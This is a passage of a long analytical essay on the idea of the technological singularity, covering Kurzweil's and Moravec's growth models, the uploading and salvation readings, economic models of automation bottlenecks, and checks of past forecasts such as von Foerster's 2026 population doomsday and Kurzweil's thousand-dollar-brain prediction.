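Kurzweil agreed with More about the surge but described its outcome differently. In the dialogue, he predicted that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to seem human in conversation. He said this would not be the singularity, because it would not immediately change human identity deeply enough. He put the singularity at around 2045.

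In this passage Kurzweil was waiting for a change in what people are, and neither a capable machine nor fast progress would be enough. He also objected when More spoke of "the remaining human future", and said he would rather call the period after the singularity post-biological than post-human. He regarded the new intelligence as still human because it would come from human designs and the study of human brains. Moravec's patient has an operation to catch up with the machines, but in Kurzweil's version people don't need to catch up because they and the machines have been growing together all along.

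*The Singularity Is Near* brought this view to a wide audience in 2005 and gave the same date. Its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the dates 2029 and 2045 and is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

"Merge" covers several ideas that people often treat as one. A brain-computer interface carries signals between a brain and a computer. Merging, in Kurzweil's sense, means that a person thinks partly in the brain and partly in machines, with the machines' share growing. Uploading means that the person no longer needs the brain. If someone switched the computer off, a person with an interface would lose a tool, an uploaded person would stop altogether, and the effect on a merged person would depend on how much of their thinking had moved. The old woman in *True Names* starts with an interface and ends, if her plan works, as an upload. No single step in between looks decisive, which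 is one reason people conflate these ideas.

Progress with interfaces is weak evidence that uploading is coming. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2008) reports that people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected brain-to-computer communication to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they ignored the great concentration each bit takes. To remove that limit, researchers would have to know much more about which brain processes correspond to which thoughts. Uploading would need far more of that knowledge, or else a copy so detailed that nobody has to understand it. Interfaces can also be very useful without any of this, and Vinge counted intimate ones among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

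Kurzweil's readers tended to group his predictions together. After finishing his 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far*. In one sentence, it lists nanobots, superintelligent AI, uploaded brains and eternal life as things that might all exist in a century but were less likely than his fellow nerds commonly supposed.

### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

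Other people took "the singularity" in the same book to mean accelerating change. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, used the word for Good's intelligence explosion, and by about 2012 some of its staff thought the name was doing harm. In *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, one of them describes a possible donor who sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked if the institute was serious. The researcher apparently saw the word, skipped the summary and sent back a criticism of Kurzweil's technology curves, which the summary never mentioned. The post blames the success of the 2005 book, after which most people understood the word as accelerating change.

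The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. According to MIRI (2013), it agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded and that had just bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute's market research had also found that researchers could feel awkward about working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". In an online discussion of the change, one participant welcomed it because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

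The institute gave up the word partly by agreement with another owner of the brand, and some of its people had already wanted to drop it. The episode is fairly good evidence that "singularity" had drifted away from superintelligence, but the drift they complained about was towards Kurzweil's curves of technological progress, not towards uploading. Uploading was never the only popular definition, and it may not have been the main one in the circles the institute cared about.

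### The singularity as a salvation story

Uploading had a great advantage over the curves because it offered people a way not to die. In a postscript to his definitions in the 2002 dialogue, More warned that the idea could turn into belief in a "Future Rapture". (For some Christians, the rapture is God suddenly taking the saved to heaven.) He thought the risk was greatest when people expected the singularity on a particular date and as the inevitable result of other people's work. He already knew of advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians".

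Kurzweil also disliked passivity but accepted only part of More's diagnosis. He replied that the human wish for salvation isn't necessarily irrational, and that perhaps people have it in order to anticipate the singularity. On this view, religions had hijacked the singularity rather than the reverse. More saw no evidence that anyone had designed humans, and asked who could have given them such a wish. He suggested that it was a side effect of the general desire to solve problems, and that it becomes irrational only when people take unfounded stories for literal fact. More had the stronger argument, because a technology of the 2040s cannot explain why people longed for heaven two thousand years ago. Kurzweil could have made the more modest point that an old wish can come true, as the wish to fly did.

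The engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted most of its June 2008 issue to the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, opens with believers who expect to upload their consciousness within decades and never face death, and explains that this is why people call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The next paragraph dates the start of the singularity to the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence. The introduction thus uses Vinge's definition and presents uploading as the attraction for believers. In the same issue, Nordmann also calls the existence of "disembodied uploaded minds" the showpiece of the vision.

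IEEE Spectrum's best argument is that Kurzweil's followers predict fabulous advances just soon enough to save their own lives. That coincidence is a good reason to check their forecasts for wishful thinking, but not to think them false, since people also hope for things that do arrive on time. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who forecasts superintelligence but expects no personal benefit. The magazine acknowledges that some versions of the singularity don't include everlasting life. Several of its contributors, including the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, were confident that machines would one day be conscious but much more doubtful that uploading would come soon enough for anyone now alive.

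Vinge had the last word in the issue. In the extract that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reprinted, a research group gets one experiment right and the result transforms the world in a matter of hours. Vinge compares this to the rise of humans among the animals. The passage describes a sudden break with everything that came before, a feature of Vinge's writing that More had objected to. This singularity resembles the rapture in its timing, but the passage includes no afterlife or salvation.

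In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues at length that Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a perfect world is about to replace an unsatisfying one and the faithful will enter it in purified bodies. In their version, uploading provides the new bodies. Geraci mainly asks why these ideas appeal to people and what influence they have, so his account can be right even if all the predictions come true.

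Defenders have answered in two main ways. Kurzweil says that his predictions come from data on the growth of computing power, which makes the dispute about the data and what can be inferred from them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity was a secular, non-mystical event that its supporters had to work for, which is close to what More wanted. Within about a year he had begun to worry that a superintelligence would not automatically be benevolent. The belief that machines may well kill everybody could still be wrong, but it is hard to explain as a wish for eternal life.

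The religious reading is therefore more useful for explaining why the uploading definition is popular than for objecting to the singularity in general. Readers can imagine uploading happening to them personally, whereas curves of computing power aren't about anyone in particular.

### Did anyone in 2026 confuse the two on purpose?

Jon Crowcroft, professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the hype about the singularity was "a deliberate confusion" with the idea of "uploading consciousness from bio to silicon" to become immortal. He called that idea "total gibberish right now". He also complained that people deliberately confuse the singularity with AGI, which he considered slightly less nonsensical but still a long way off.

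The charge is that people who promote AI blur the two ideas, and that they do it on purpose. The declarations give little support to either claim. As the press reported them, the statements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis were about AI and did not mention uploading. The closest is a passage in Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which imagines high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces and expects that some people will decide to "plug in". Using such an interface is not uploading, because people who plug in still have their brains. Crowcroft's article gives no example of an executive who did what he describes.

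A weaker version of the charge, that speakers may have benefited from an association they never mentioned, is more plausible. Musk also owns Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and he left the word undefined, so listeners could give it whatever meaning they already associated with it. Showing that speakers benefited would require evidence of what their audiences took them to mean, and showing that they did so deliberately would require much more.

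Crowcroft also makes uploading too central to the history by calling it "the human singularity idea", as if writers on AI had borrowed the word from it. Vinge had already used the word for the arrival of superhuman minds. Crowcroft grants that we are slowly approaching a point where AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself, although he regards this as one more case of people using tools to make better tools. Even if uploading is absurd, whether AI has reached that point remains an open question.

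Editors, however, still put the subjects side by side. In November 2026 Fortune published a package called "Welcome to the Singularity". One part, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), has a section on whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. That section features Kurzweil and the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many enhancements the person who remains "may not even be you", so people might end their own lives without knowing it. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appear elsewhere in the piece, on whether AI can have good values.

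In Fortune, Kurzweil takes a broad view of merging with AI. He says humans have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this expands who we are because we built the machine. By that standard, humanity has begun to merge with AI even without brain implants. His answer leaves open whether an individual could ever exist without their brain.

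## Stating accelerating change as a claim that can be tested

Kurzweil's merger is hard to date because he does not specify how much of a person's thinking has to move into machines before it counts. His definition of the singularity as a period of very rapid change has a similar gap, but it is easier to fill. Anyone who uses that definition needs to specify a quantity, a unit of time and a threshold. Unlike "technology is moving incredibly fast", the claim "world economic output will double within a single year" includes all three, so anyone with the statistics can check it.

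Different choices can give opposite answers. The number of transistors on a chip can double in two years while the economy grows by 5 or 6 per cent. AI models might improve by the same amount with each generation while the generations come closer and closer together, so progress would be steady per generation but accelerating per year. The threshold is the hardest to choose, since almost any figure looks arbitrary. Some growth curves have a natural turning point that could serve as the threshold, but the exponential, which people mention most often in this context, does not.

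### Why an exponential has no knee

In his 2002 dialogue with More, Kurzweil says that exponential growth starts slowly and becomes explosive after it passes the "knee of the curve". Where that knee appears depends on the range the chart covers. If something doubles every year and the vertical axis is just tall enough for the last value, the curve always reaches a tenth of the chart's height about 3.3 years before the right-hand edge. On a chart that stops at the start of 2010, the knee appears in late 2006. On one that stops at the start of 2030, it appears in late 2026, and 2006 lies on the flat part. This happens because moving along an exponential by a fixed number of years multiplies every value by the same factor, so each stretch of the curve is an enlarged copy of the one before.

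The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes the psychological effect. In Seth (2026), *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he points out that from anywhere on the curve the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, which tempts people to think they are always on the verge of a great transition. (He adds that every point on an exponential is an inflection point. That is loose usage, since an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends, and an exponential never does.)

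In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised two "mathematical quibbles" about the singularity. The first is that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches a mathematical singularity, unlike 1/(1 − t), which reaches one at t = 1. The second is that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the value by equal factors. Whether intelligence grows exponentially therefore depends on how one measures it, and nobody has established the right scale.

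A finite-time singularity survives that change of scale, because the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) also becomes infinite at t = 1. A scale with a maximum would hide the singularity. AI researchers mostly measure ability with benchmarks, whose scores cannot exceed 100 per cent because they record the fraction of a set of tasks that a system can solve (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

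Exponential growth can still reach a threshold chosen for other reasons. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it becomes infinite in finite time. Exponential growth can produce only the weak kind, and its date depends on how far machines are from the human level. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in about five years. Kendiukhov assumes, as an illustration, that the brain had 100 times the computing power of the best machines of about 2019, so machines would catch up in about ten years. But the estimates he cites for the brain range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, against 10^17 for the machines. On the lowest estimate, machines had already passed the threshold,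 and on the highest they needed about 40 more years.

A change from one growth rate to another can also have a date. METR, for example, found that AI progress sped up in late 2025. Such a change is a better candidate for the start of a singularity than any point on a single exponential.

### What Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about

Some growth formulas give a date without anyone having to choose a threshold. Kurzweil and Moravec found by email in 1999 that few assumptions are needed to get such a formula. Both assumed that computers produce "world knowledge" (W), meaning knowledge of how to design and build computers, at a rate proportional to their computing power (V). Leaving out constants, this is dW/dt = V, where dW/dt is the speed at which W grows.

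Kurzweil also assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = W. Then dW/dt = W, and both quantities grow exponentially. Moravec thought this too pessimistic because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If one invention halves the work a computation needs and another doubles the number of circuits that fit in a given space, together they quadruple computing power. Ten such inventions multiply it by 1,024. This suggests V = exp(W), so equal additions to knowledge multiply computing power by equal factors. Then dW/dt = exp(W), and knowledge and computing power both become infinite at a finite date.

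*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) also shows how a singularity could follow a long period of ordinary-looking growth. If a constant number of people do all the work, knowledge (W) grows steadily (dW/dt = 1) and computing power (V) grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers gradually add their own contribution, so that dW/dt = 1 + V, computing power follows almost the same exponential for a long time before it explodes. Seven doublings before the singularity, the two curves differ by less than 1 per cent. Three doublings before, the difference is 14 per cent, and one doubling before, computing power is twice what Moore's law predicts. If each doubling takes two years, an observer would see almost nothing unusual until the last decade. A long record of exponential growth is therefore only weak evidence against a singularity of this kind.

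Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. But the singularity remained when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), and even for V = W², which follows if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil concluded that whether the singularity is a wall or a surge depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

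The difference is easier to test if one eliminates W, which nobody can measure, and asks how the growth rate of computing power, V, changes as V rises. When V quadruples, its percentage growth rate stays the same if V = W, doubles if V = W², and quadruples if V = exp(W). The two men were really disagreeing about how the growth rate changes, which one can check in records of computer performance.

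Neither questioned their shared assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to total computing power. Hal Finney did, in a mailing-list message that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*. He expected diminishing returns, and thought that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Whether his objection rules out a singularity depends on how computing power (V) is assumed to increase with knowledge (W). If knowledge grows only with the square root of computing power, V = W² gives exponential growth without a singularity. With V = exp(W), the square root is exp(W/2), and growth still becomes infinite at a finite date.

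### Which formulas reach infinity

All these cases follow one rule. Suppose the speed of growth depends only on the present level, so that dW/dt = f(W), and f is always positive. W then takes time dW/f(W) to rise by a tiny amount dW. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(W). If the integral is finite, W becomes infinite after exactly that much time, and if it diverges, W never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

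The table gives examples, several from Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). In each case W starts at 1, the unit of time is arbitrary, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| dW/dt | W at time t | When W becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| W | exp(t) | Never |
| W(1 + ln W) | exp(exp(t) − 1) | Never |
| W(1 + (ln W)²) | exp(tan t) | t = 1.57 |
| W^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | t = 10 |
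| W² | 1/(1 − t) | t = 1 |
| exp(W) | −ln(0.368 − t) | t = 0.368 |

Growth formulas with an exponent above 1, such as W^1.1 and W², produce hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and W reaches infinity on a finite date. The second row, W ln W, produces a double exponential. Its percentage growth rate grows exponentially, so it overtakes every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date. Squaring the logarithm in that row is enough to produce a singularity. Multiplying W ln W by ln(ln W), then by the logarithm of that, and so on, never produces one, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does.

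Kurzweil preferred the double exponential because his data showed computing power doubling ever faster during the twentieth century, which V = W alone could not produce. He assumed that spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially, which changes the equation to dW/dt = N·W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to N, so knowledge grows double exponentially.

But the solution Kurzweil printed in the 2002 dialogue is a different function, with computing power proportional to (b^(ct))^(dt), where b, c and d are constants. Multiplying the exponents gives b^(cd·t²), an exponential of t squared, whereas a double exponential has the form b^(c^t). Suppose both curves have a growth rate of 10 per cent in year 10 and 20 per cent in year 20. The rate for the exponential of t squared rises by one percentage point each year and reaches 100 per cent in year 100. By then the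 rate for the double exponential, which doubles every decade, is 5,120 per cent.

Sandberg repeats the mistake in his survey, calling exp(Ct²) a double exponential. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The curve he had fitted to computing data in 2002 was also a true double exponential, whose growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so his dates do not depend on the mistake.

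Sandberg objects more convincingly to the assumption about spending. Kurzweil has spending grow on a fixed schedule, but richer and better-informed societies would presumably spend more on computers. Sandberg says that any such feedback would bring back the finite-time singularity, which is nearly right. Feedback proportional to any power of W, however small, would bring it back, but feedback proportional to the logarithm of W gives only the double exponential in the table.

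Kurzweil defends the logarithm in *The Singularity Is Near* by comparing knowledge to a network. When the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. That value may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users, in which case the network's total value grows as n log n. Ord finds a similar formula plausible for AI research if each researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues, though he adds that duplicated work or harder problems could easily change the result. Kurzweil's other reason is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are finite. This is a poor reason for choosing the double exponential, because it would also outgrow any finite supply of matter and energy, though later.

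### How the date depends on the exponent

In the equation dW/dt = k·W^(1+e), k is a constant and e is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate is k·W^e. If e = 0, this rate is constant. If e = 1, it doubles whenever W doubles, and if e = 0.1, it rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling. When e is positive, integrating shows that W reaches infinity after a time of 1/(e × the initial growth rate).

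If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, continuously compounded, the results are these:

| e | Years until W becomes infinite | Length of the first three doublings, in years | Growth rate in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25, 12.5, 6.25 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 33.5, 31.2, 29.1 | 2.2% |
| 0 | Never | 34.7, 34.7, 34.7 | 2% |

With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into 50 years. With e = 0.1, the first doubling takes only about a year less than it would on a plain exponential. To tell whether growth will become infinite in 500 years or never, a forecaster would have to detect that difference despite wars, recessions and changes in how statisticians collect the data. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his survey is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. The example supports him, but it also shows that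 radical growth may take centuries when the increasing returns are small.

Random variation makes the claim even harder to test. Kendiukhov simulated growth with e = 1 and added noise. In one set of runs, the formula without noise exploded after 25 periods. With noise, growth exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and in some runs it did not explode within the 200 periods he simulated. Strong noise also made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

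The same formula can provide a test that does not require W to become infinite, which nobody could observe. Suppose the threshold is a growth rate of 20 per cent a year, ten times the initial rate. Growth reaches it in year 45 if e = 1 and in year 450 if e = 0.1. An observer could confirm this from the statistics.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The argument so far depends on a single quantity that feeds on itself, but an economy has many parts, and some are much harder to speed up than others. In his reply to Kurzweil, More accepted that computing might follow the double exponential but expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones. One of his examples was that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s. He said he had no way to model this drag formally.

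*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion in economic models. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, as in a double exponential. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in hyperbolic growth. Steady exponential growth is not an explosion of either type.

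They tentatively place Kurzweil in Type I and Vinge in Type II. The first placement fits Kurzweil's equations, but the second has little support in Vinge's 1993 essay, which contains no equations. Vinge expected more intelligent minds to appear "on a still-shorter time scale", but shrinking intervals add up to a finite total only if they shrink quickly enough. Intervals that halve each time have a finite total, while intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued forever, do not.

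If machines can do every task in producing goods, and technology keeps improving at a steady rate, the result is Type I. If they can do every task in producing ideas, the result can be Type II. In the simplest version of the second case, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where A is the stock of ideas and φ is a positive number. This is the formula from the worked example with different letters.

The effect of partial automation depends on how well one task can stand in for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another, and the tasks that are hardest to improve limit total output. Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine for work that a machine can do and one for work that only people can do. Even an infinitely fast machine makes the project only ten times faster. Aghion and colleagues call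 such limiting tasks weak links and connect them with the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. As some sectors become more productive, their products become cheaper, and spending shifts to the sectors that have hardly improved.

Weak links can keep economic growth from accelerating even if automation never stops. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100 per cent. Growth still settles at a constant exponential rate, and workers receive about two thirds of all income, though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

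If the elasticity is exactly one, by contrast, growth explodes once a large enough share of tasks is automated. In a simple case, where output is proportional to the stock of ideas and old ideas neither help nor hinder the search for new ones, the automated shares of production and research must add up to more than one. Automating 60 per cent of each would be enough. If the elasticity is above one, growth can explode without any new automation, because machines can make up for a lack of people. Aghion and colleagues take that as a reason to regard values below one as the natural case. Their inference is reasonable, since growth has not exploded, but the elasticity in research done by AI may differ from that in past research.

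Whether weak links prevent a singularity remains open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the upper limit on research capacity if computing power were unlimited but people still had to do some tasks. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the limit is 10 times the human-only level if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and 100 times if the elasticity of substitution is one half. The limit is finite for any fixed share below 100 per cent, but it rises without bound as the share approaches 100. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports models by Jones and Tonetti in which weak links slow growth, and another model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The speed at which machines take over the last few tasks may therefore matter more than the share they already do.

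The same condition appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which expresses the strength of the feedback in AI research as a number, r. If r is below 1, diminishing returns make progress fade. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. The historical estimates it cites range from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours an explosion. According to the paper, however, automation had not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close. This is compatible with Naam's estimate that the present loop is too weak to sustain itself, because feedback can be weak now and still become explosive with more automation.

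### What infinity can mean in a finite world

Nothing anyone can count or build will actually become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes otherwise. He argues that growth must stop short of infinity because each trip around the feedback loop takes time. Researchers have to design a chip and a factory has to make it before it can help with the next design. If each trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before a given date, and finitely many finite improvements never add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each improvement may be much larger than the last.

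A model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows the effect of setting a minimum time for each doubling of computer speed. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that each doubling must take at least a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, when the original formula gives infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start and still doubling every month. Their speed remains finite, but most people would still consider the change extraordinary.

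The date of infinity is therefore best read as the date before which some process that the formula leaves out has to take over. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, which physicists use with confidence although the equations produce infinities in extreme conditions. A growth formula can likewise describe a long stretch of history well and fail near its end. The formula can't be used to predict what comes next, which could be steady growth at a high rate, a plateau or a collapse. In a model of cities that Sandberg describes, faster-than-exponential growth uses up the available resources and then reverses unless a major innovation restarts it, and each innovation has to come sooner than the last.

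A forecaster who gives such a date should therefore say how fast growth could become before the formula fails. If the formula fails once the economy doubles every ten years, its predictions for the years just before the date are irrelevant. If it holds until the economy doubles every month, growth would by then have passed almost any threshold for defining the singularity as a rate of change.

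## Dating a singularity from growth data and checking the dates

A growth formula with an exponent above 1 becomes infinite at some date. To find that date, a forecaster chooses a series of figures and fits the formula to it. Anyone can then check the forecast against later figures, usually long before the date arrives. The most famous date of this kind, 13 November 2026, has passed.

### The population formula

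In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that the human population's percentage growth rate rises with its size, because people can communicate and a larger population can therefore cooperate better against nature. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle.

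The resulting curve is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where N is the number of people, t is the year and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. The best fit to the 24 estimates was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the predicted date. The equation's typical error was only 7 per cent over almost two thousand years of data. The 0.87 in the date corresponds to 13 November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was named for effect. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite number of people and used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth. The paper ends by recommending that families have just over two children on average.

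For the middle of 1960, subtracting 1960.5 from 2026.87 gives 66.37 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by 63.6 gives the formula's figure of 2.8 billion people. The table compares the formula's figures for later years with United Nations estimates.

| Middle of | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
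| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 | 15.5% |

For about thirty years the forecast looked, if anything, too low. A bibliography kept by Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts population ahead of the curve as late as 1994, halfway to doomsday, though with the constants above and current estimates the two are almost equal that year. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to around 2000. On November 13, 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive, while the formula gives about 480 billion for the middle of that year.

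Actual population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. It fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the population itself dropped below the curve. In 1987 the population was still above the curve, but only because of earlier growth. The growth rate is therefore the first thing to check in a forecast of this kind.

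The fit failed mainly because birth rates fell, as Faktoje (2024) points out. Women had about five children each on average in 1960 and have fewer than two and a half now. For most of history, producing more food meant that more children survived, and the larger population found further improvements. In the twentieth century, people increasingly used the gains to become richer and had smaller families. New ideas no longer led to faster population growth, though a larger population may still have produced more ideas. No one could have foreseen this change from the 24 estimates, because it had not yet happened on a large enough scale.

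The date was also less certain than the 7 per cent error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers move doomsday to about 2100 and set k to 1.17, which still gives a reasonable fit. But that version predicts population growth of 1.6 per cent a year in 2026, and the actual rate is below 1 per cent, so it fails in the same way as the original.

### Singularities that earlier observers could have found

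Von Foerster and his colleagues tested their method by asking what earlier rulers could have predicted with the data of their own time. Charlemagne could have got within 300 years of the right doomsday, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They took this as a sign that the forecast was getting closer to the true date, but the errors shrank largely because less time was left. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors were each about a quarter of the time remaining, and Napoleon's was about a seventh. Applied to the 66 years that remained in 1960, those fractions suggest an error of 9 to 17 years, rather than 5.5, even if the formula is correct.

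A forecaster in almost any century could have fitted growth data with a curve that has a singularity in the future, and every predicted date that has passed so far has been wrong. For example, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the American historian Henry Adams began in 1904 with the rate at which coal output doubled and inferred a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so Adams must have added the extra acceleration himself.

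Some series seem to place the singularity near the present however one analyses them. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits curves to two lists of major milestones in the history of the universe and of life, including the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. The number of milestones per year follows 2.054/(2029 − t) on one list and 1.886/(2027 − t) on the other, where t is the year. The first formula implies a milestone about every four years in 2020 and about one a year by the end of 2026. The second implies roughly one a fortnight in December 2026, but it would be hard to name even one development from that month as significant as the Cambrian explosion.

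The likeliest explanation is how people make such lists. They remember recent events in more detail, so they might include three milestones from the last thousand years, three from the ten thousand before that and three from the hundred thousand before that. A list with this spacing produces a hyperbola that becomes infinite close to the date when its author wrote it. Someone in 1700 who made a list in the same way would have found a singularity around 1700. (Bellina and colleagues warn against using their constants for long-term prediction and, much like Ord, point out that a model that advances in separate steps never reaches infinity.)

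It helps to count something that people have less freedom to choose, but the pattern of growth can still change. The same paper finds that the number of US patents rose very rapidly until about 1860 and then settled into ordinary exponential growth. Someone fitting a curve to the patent counts in 1860 could have found a singularity that the following decades of data did not support.

The objection shows that a good fit is not enough to trust a date, but a hyperbola can still be useful for forecasting. Someone who fitted one to world population in 1800 would have predicted the next 150 years much better than someone who fitted an exponential, because the growth rate rose. Such curves have predicted the direction of change better than its end point. The same caution applies to new dates, such as the singularity around 2040 that Heylighen derives from a hyperbolic model of innovation in *Accelerating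 Socio-Technological Evolution*.

### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Ray Kurzweil chose a series that engineers can measure, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In his 2002 dialogue with More, he estimated the capacity of a human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He then extended his curve for twentieth-century computers and read off four dates, which More and Kurzweil give as follows:

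| Computing power | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | One cent | 2037 |
| All human brains (10 billion) | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | One cent | 2059 |

The first of these can now be checked. In 2023 the fastest consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, had a list price of $1,599 and could do about 83 trillion calculations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. That is 52 trillion per $1,000, or about 1/400 of Kurzweil's figure. Nvidia also advertised 1,321 trillion operations a second for the much less precise arithmetic that AI models can use, assuming the chip can skip many of the zeros. Even by that generous measure, $1,000 bought about 1/24 of a brain's computing capacity, not counting the price of the rest of the computer.

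Kurzweil expected errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power to matter little, because even a factor of ten or more would shift the dates by only a few years. That holds on his curve, where computing power more than doubles every year by 2023 and a factor of ten takes about three years. But actual growth has been slower. His formula gives 8 billion calculations a second per $1,000 for 2002. To get from there to the 52 trillion of 2023, computing power had to double about every 20 months, whereas his formula averages a doubling about every 12. If computing power per dollar now doubles every two years, the 24-fold shortfall will take about nine years to make up and the 400-fold one about seventeen. Computing power equal to a brain's would then be available for $1,000 between 2032 and 2040, and Kurzweil's later dates would slip further because his curve keeps steepening.

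Kurzweil predicted exponential growth fairly well, since computing power per dollar rose several thousandfold in two decades. But the result was poor evidence for his double exponential, because the doubling time was supposed to shrink and did not. The miss also matters less for AI than Kurzweil might have thought in 2002. Companies spent billions of dollars on chips that were individually too weak, rather than waiting for a thousand-dollar computer to match the brain, and the resulting models can now do many things that he expected from cheaper hardware.

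### World output

In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the most careful attempt to estimate when the economy would reach a singularity. He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE and added chance to the growth equation. In his model, chance events change the path of later growth. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people to produce the next century's growth. Von Foerster's method instead assumes that the data scatter around one fixed curve, so it treats the effect of a plague or a war as an error in one data point.

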